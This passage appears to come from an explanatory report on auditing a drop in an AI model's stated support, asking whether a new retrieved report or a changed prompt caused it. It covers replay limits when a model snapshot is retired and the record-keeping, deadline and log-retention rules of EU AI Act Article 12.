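Replay requires access to the same model. If the provider had withdrawn the snapshot before the review, the auditor could still check the hash chain, rescore the 120 saved answers and read the report and both prompts. She could confirm the fall but couldn't separate its two possible causes, because only two of the forty saved September answers came from searches that didn't return the new report.

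A measurement on 3 September, after the report arrived but before the prompt changed, would have separated the effects of the two without a replay. Repeating the main questions after each change is therefore an easy precaution. When a provider announces a model's retirement, the company should also finish any outstanding replays before the shutdown date.

The auditor can run the four combinations on the model's successor. If the new prompt lowers support there too, it becomes a more plausible cause of the original fall, but the two models may respond differently to the same instruction. If she or the provider has kept the old weights, a replay is still possible, though she would have to trust any results the provider produced for her. Otherwise, the cause remains undecidable, and she should list the answers that would have settled it.

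### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of ..." throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use.

The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. aai-institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, but presents drift detection as one way to monitor a system after release.

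Under the Act, high-risk systems include those for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of the regulated products listed in Annex I. The planning consultancy's assistant would probably not qualify, and even for systems that do, Article 12 doesn't mention stated positions.

The logging duty was originally to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments adopted in July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duty covers systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

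Zhao reports that two logging standards were still unfinished in September 2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

Providers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Six months would be too short for the parking case, because a provider that kept logs only that long could delete the 3 March logs on 3 September, five days before the measurement that revealed the fall.
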